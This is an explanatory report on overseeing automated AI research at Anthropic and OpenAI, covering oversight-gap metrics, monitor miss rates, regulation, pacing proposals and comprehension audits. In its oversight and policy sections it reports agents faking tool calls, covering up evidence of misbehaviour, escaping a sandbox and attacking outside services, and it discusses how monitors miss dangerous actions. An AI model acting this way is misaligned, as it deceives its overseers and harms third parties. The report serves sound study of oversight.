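A threshold based on forecasts can take effect before the danger arrives, which is useful when progress is fast, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They can, at least in principle, compare an observed speed-up with data, while a company's forecast is partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and decided when the company had met it. METR could publish its disagreement, subject to redaction, but had no authority over the decision.

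### The gap between oversight needed and oversight supplied

Chan and colleagues offer a way to tell whether controls are keeping up. *Oversight demand* is the amount of oversight that the research process needs. The *oversight gap* is the difference between this and the oversight that people actually achieve:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

*Oversight capacity*, the ability to provide oversight, differs from the amount of oversight done, because a company with good reviewers and monitoring tools may still skip a review to save time or money.

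Automating research increases the need for oversight. Agents produce code and experiments faster than people do, and their errors may be more frequent or harder to spot. If agents also speed up progress, each decision about the next model becomes riskier. Meanwhile, researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors, which tests of staff understanding could measure. OpenAI's September post describes a possible early sign of this loss. It says agents have become so good at troubleshooting that fewer researchers attend the sessions where colleagues used to help them, and one team has stopped holding sessions.

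Automation can also narrow the gap by freeing people's time for review and by letting companies monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues add that agents' extensive logs make their work easier to audit than a person's. The July incident at OpenAI, when agents faked tool calls, is a reason for caution about relying on those logs. METR's *Updates* page summarizes an October post which argues that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

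Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics to track these changes. The companies' posts contain figures for some of them.

| Proposed metric | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Not among its three measurements | A section of the November post |
| Distribution of computing power | Split between AI research and safety research for one week in July | Use by different classes of model during the summer's restrictions |
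| Spending on AI compared with staff | Not among its three measurements | Agent use compared with labour costs |
| Incidents of AI subversion | Shares of agent actions blocked and flagged | An account of the July incident |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Not among its three measurements | A statement that people make these decisions, with no measured rate |
| Later checks on whether oversight caught errors | Not among its three measurements | Not in the September post |

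The companies mostly publish measures of activity. The metric in the last row would be the most informative about the gap, and according to Chan and colleagues it also takes the most effort. To measure it, someone has to recheck finished work and count the errors that reviewers missed.

Anthropic's monitoring figures illustrate why it is needed. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000. A low rate could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely notices. If every blocked action was dangerous and the monitor catches a share c of dangerous actions, the number it misses is:

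missed = blocked × (1 − c) / c

A monitor that blocked 20,000 actions would have missed about 2,200 if it catches 90% of the actions it should block, and 20,000 if it catches half. The published rate would be the same in both cases. METR lists two three-week exercises in which outside testers found new vulnerabilities in the companies' monitoring, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October.

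A second Anthropic system reviews agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. Almost all of the oversight comes from AI systems judging other AI systems, though reading so few transcripts may be a sensible use of people's time if the ranking is good.

### Rules for models that never leave the company

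Product laws usually apply when a company sells something, so they may never cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Such a model can still write code for its successors and act on the company's systems.

The European Union's AI Act is the furthest advanced. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. It is less clear whether these powers cover internal research. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. The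 Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as this month.

In the United States, the nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 29. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the December Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might audit against, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Because the accord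 covers a company's internal controls as well as its products, an audit could include models that the company never releases.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in their additional provisions for systems inside a company.

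| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to internal research |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with formal investigations reportedly close | Disputed because of the research exemption |
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditors due by December 31 | Covers internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
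| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but by the time a company applied, the model might already have spent months helping to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act addresses internal use most directly, but it is only a draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. IFP cites a trend in which the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continued, the length would grow almost sixfold before those measures applied.

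### The proposal to pace automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the letter, companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good response.

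IFP found empirical support for the first claim, but stressed that nobody knows how much full automation would accelerate progress. Data shortages could slow it, as could a failure to extend success on checkable problems, such as mathematics, to messier ones. The second and third claims rest more on qualitative arguments. The risks IFP considers most plausible are new offensive capabilities that arrive before defences, loss of control over models, and a concentration of power in a company whose private models are far ahead of the public ones.

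The letter does not define pacing. IFP proposes a conditional version, in which governments or companies would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that activity to something else, such as making existing AI more widely useful, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. Progress under this scheme could still be much faster than today.

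OpenAI's experience last summer suggests how such a reallocation works without a plan. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model further because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

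These percentages imply that other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as the Astra class (0.592 × 0.85 / 0.172), so total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction reduced use of the model it targeted but barely reduced the amount of research. A pacing rule that covers one model or one activity would probably have a similar effect, and whether that makes research safer depends on which models or activities use the computing power instead.

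A threshold also needs a measurement that companies can share. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

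L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(word i | earlier words)

Here N is the number of words (in practice, fragments of words) and p is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. If a model always gave the right word a probability of one in ten, L would be ln 10, or about 2.3. A better model has a lower loss.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Another is that it does not change when a meta-agent improves the harness around a model. A limit on loss alone would not have captured any of the gains that agents made on the ARC-AGI-3 games by rewriting their own harness.

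### Whether to intervene now

Some of the strongest calls for intervention come from people who run the research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September Pachocki asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing, and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Competing companies have a reason to prefer common rules, since one that slows down alone may fall behind. Large companies may also find it easier than smaller rivals to comply with new rules, so their support is not enough to show that the rules are good.

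The July incident strengthens the case because it is direct evidence that internal systems can harm outsiders. By IFP's account, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a sandbox, take over a computing cluster and attack outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Monitoring was in place at the time. The incident does not show that automated research caused the failure or that slower research would have prevented it.

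Opponents of restrictions can point to their costs. IFP warns that a slowdown would put at risk the benefits more advanced AI could bring, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. Rules could also favour less cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator whose powers a future government misuses. Some critics doubt that the danger is near. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports the investor Ben Horowitz's view that models still fail to meet four conditions for building improved successors. Anthropic itself has described a future in which progress stalls at about today's level, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and has noted that even self-improving AI would have to wait decades to learn the effects of taking a drug for decades.

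Much of this dispute concerns limits on the pace of research, but there is little evidence for setting any particular limit. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold acceleration, so a numerical cap based on it would be close to arbitrary. The case for disclosure and outside inspection depends much less on which forecast is right. Regulators need to know early if research is accelerating, and better data would help prevent unnecessary rules if it is not.

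IFP's 23 recommendations mostly follow this logic. They include legal requirements for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry, which would answer Anthropic's objection that disclosure helps competitors. IFP also wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, because companies and countries will have little reason to honour a limit if they cannot check that their rivals do too.

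## Comprehension audits: testing whether the developers understand what AI built

AI agents now do much of the work behind the decisions that people at Anthropic and OpenAI approve, and an approval means little if the person giving it does not understand that work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing that understanding. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. If they could not explain the work, the company would have to pause whatever depends on it. No company has tried the scheme yet.

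The proposal tries to give substance to an earlier commitment. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which scientists and policy experts from China and the West discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would apply to a model that builds its successor. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), records that Hadfield took part in the Beijing meeting that produced it.

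The statement does not define approval. A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) noted that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argued that oversight becomes meaningless when people's understanding falls below some level, and suggested regularly checking that understanding without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues add auditors, grades and consequences to such checks.

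### What happens in an audit

The auditors examine a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and it may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

The auditors need expert technical knowledge of the field and months of access to the company. They prepare by reading the code, plans and results without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice that might last 90 minutes. Team members may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it accepted the work, so team members must disclose anything they learned afterwards.

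The team can pool its knowledge, as long as at least one person can answer on each important aspect. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What the team must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team did the work | Explain these thoroughly, including why it made its main choices |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Show good knowledge and appropriate care |
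| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than researchers in the field generally can |

A team passes the audit if it shows at least the minimum acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It gets a conditional pass if it has a gap in its understanding of a noncritical part, or a gap because a colleague recently left, and it must close the gap by a deadline. It fails if it has even one critical gap.

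Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well and says the program excludes any training run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

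In the second case, an engineer reran a benchmark after a strange first result and reported only the second. He can list the likely causes and explain why he did not investigate further, but when the auditor presses him, he admits he cannot justify leaving out the first result. The team passes, with a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously. An audit tests whether people understand their work, so a pass is weak evidence that the work is correct.

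### Appeals and escalation

The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If it still disagrees, it or its managers can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board may order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues want the board to rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, because the team could study before a second one. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

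After a failed audit, the team pauses development of the audited work, and the company cannot release anything that depends on it, even for internal testing. A senior executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem, and the pause ends when the auditors verify the fix. If the audit meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does, so a team gains nothing by stalling.

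After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases and add safeguards. If failures are widespread, the company also has to change its safety rules and research processes. It would need to retest an older release before restoring it, as the permission experiments showed.

### How many audits are enough

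Auditors cannot examine everything, so they have to sample. Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. If auditors choose n contributions at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed for a chosen detection probability P:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For a failure rate of 25% and a detection probability of 99%, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 ≈ 16.01, which rounds up to 17.

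| Share that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent. The second assumption does not hold if auditors take several contributions from one team, because people who misunderstand one contribution may well misunderstand the next. The failure rate in the formula is the share of audits that fail, which may be lower than the share of contributions that are poorly understood. If a quarter of contributions are poorly understood but auditors recognise only half of these, the effective rate is 12.5%, and auditors need 35 audits for a 99% chance of detection.

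If 17 audits in a row produced passes, the failure rate could still plausibly be 16%, since a rate that high would produce 17 straight passes about 5% of the time (0.84¹⁷). Random sampling is also a poor way to find one particular dangerous contribution. If a company had 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 audits would have a 1.7% chance of including it.

The scheme therefore lets auditors choose some contributions because of warning signs, such as a sharp fall in review comments. These audits should find more problems, but their failure rate is weak evidence about the company as a whole, so Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting their results separately from the others.

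### Code review in open-source AI projects

To see whether human attention is already declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each period, they counted how many accepted changes a person other than the author had reviewed, and how many comments people had left on specific lines.

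| Type of change | Share reviewed, early 2024 | Share reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | about 50% | 20% | about 1.8 | 0.80 |

The share of non-AI changes that people reviewed stayed near 80%, but the comment rate for these changes fell to 46% of its early-2024 level. The comment rate for changes with detected AI use was 36% of the same early-2024 non-AI level. The last row covers 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in one quarter, whether or not they used AI. In projects that were active throughout the study, the share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell much less, to 44%.

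Much of the decline in the comment rate comes from larger changes. The study's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603, while the number of comments on it fell from 1.45 to 1.10. The average reviewed change with detected AI use had 772 lines and 1.11 comments. Reviewers therefore left about as many comments on each AI-assisted change as on any other, even though it contained more code. This still suggests that people examine each line less closely.

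The comment rate is only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, or comment on spelling and miss the main fault. Cleaner code may need fewer comments, automated reviewers may now make the routine ones, and the line counts include software-generated files. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the comparison between AI and non-AI changes is imprecise, and the 17% of submitted changes with detected AI use in the last quarter is a minimum.

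AI companies may differ from these projects in either direction. Their employees might discuss code in person, or might have stopped reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A few such remarks do not show how common this is, and the companies' published figures on automated research do not measure what their staff understand.

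### Do people learn less when AI writes the code?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 mostly junior developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code particularly need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

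The results varied with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. People chose their own approach and the groups were tiny, so the approach may not have caused the difference. The experiment also measured whether people learned something new, not whether experienced researchers lose skills they already have.

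A second experiment is closer to an audit, because participants answered questions about their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built better games but did much worse on questions about what was in their code and what it did.

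The seven students who reviewed and accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. The reviewers had started with more knowledge than the other agent users, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. If the same holds for professionals, a team that carefully reviews everything its agents write could still fail a comprehension audit.

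Other evidence is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among those who asked for explanations. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions. Audits might encourage developers to ask for explanations rather than solutions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

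### Objections to the scheme

Bodkin and colleagues respond to several objections, with varying success.

| Objection | Their reply | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: nobody can fully explain how large models work | Auditors do not ask for more than the field knows | A team can pass without knowing why its model behaves dangerously |
| Independence: auditors may depend on the company for money or access | Outside bodies should oversee auditors, and companies should not choose their own | There are few leading AI companies and few qualified auditors, and access is mostly voluntary |
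| Cramming: people may study for the meeting or use AI to answer | Short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the work make this harder | Cheating can be common when supervision is weak |
| Scapegoating: employees may take the blame for systems they cannot control | Responsibility is collective, managers own the remedies, and results cannot affect performance reviews | Colleagues will still know whose work delayed a release |

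Cheating was a serious problem in Shen and Tamkin's early trials. In the first, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite stricter warnings. Those participants worked online without screen recording, so cheating should be much harder in a live meeting with experts.

The hardest objection is that AI reviewers could replace human understanding. They can read every change, while people would need to slow the research down to keep up. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful addition, but want people to understand the work until there is a strong, documented case that a system is safe without human understanding. Their caution has some support. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments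 even if no AI system tries to sabotage it, because many of the tasks are hard to check. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can also struggle to understand code.

But human reviewers also miss a lot, as the studies of AutoML users showed. The best AI auditors found more than 80% of the planted tampering in agent designs. A fair test would give the same faulty research to people, AI reviewers and teams of both, and compare the results. Until someone runs that test, the argument for human understanding rests partly on accountability. Someone must be able to decide that a project should stop and give reasons that do not come from the system under review.

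A comprehension audit tests the people who did the work, but the decision to release the system may belong to an executive who is never tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a statement of what they do and do not understand about the system, the safety argument and the decision. Tests would then check whether they can explain the material, reason about it, predict outcomes, challenge claims and revise their view. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them.

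### The proposed pilot

Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot at a leading AI company, without binding pauses. Two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then conduct 22 audits at a rate of two a week. If 10% of contributions would fail, this gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and access. At the same rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate with 99% probability would take 45 weeks, so a company would need more auditors to get an answer every quarter.

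One criterion for success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings. As with LinkedIn's automated judge, a high agreement rate means little if nearly all ratings are passes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

The pilot also could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to notice that they didn't. Auditors could check this by questioning volunteers about work they had only read about the day before. If they passed, the audit would be too easy.
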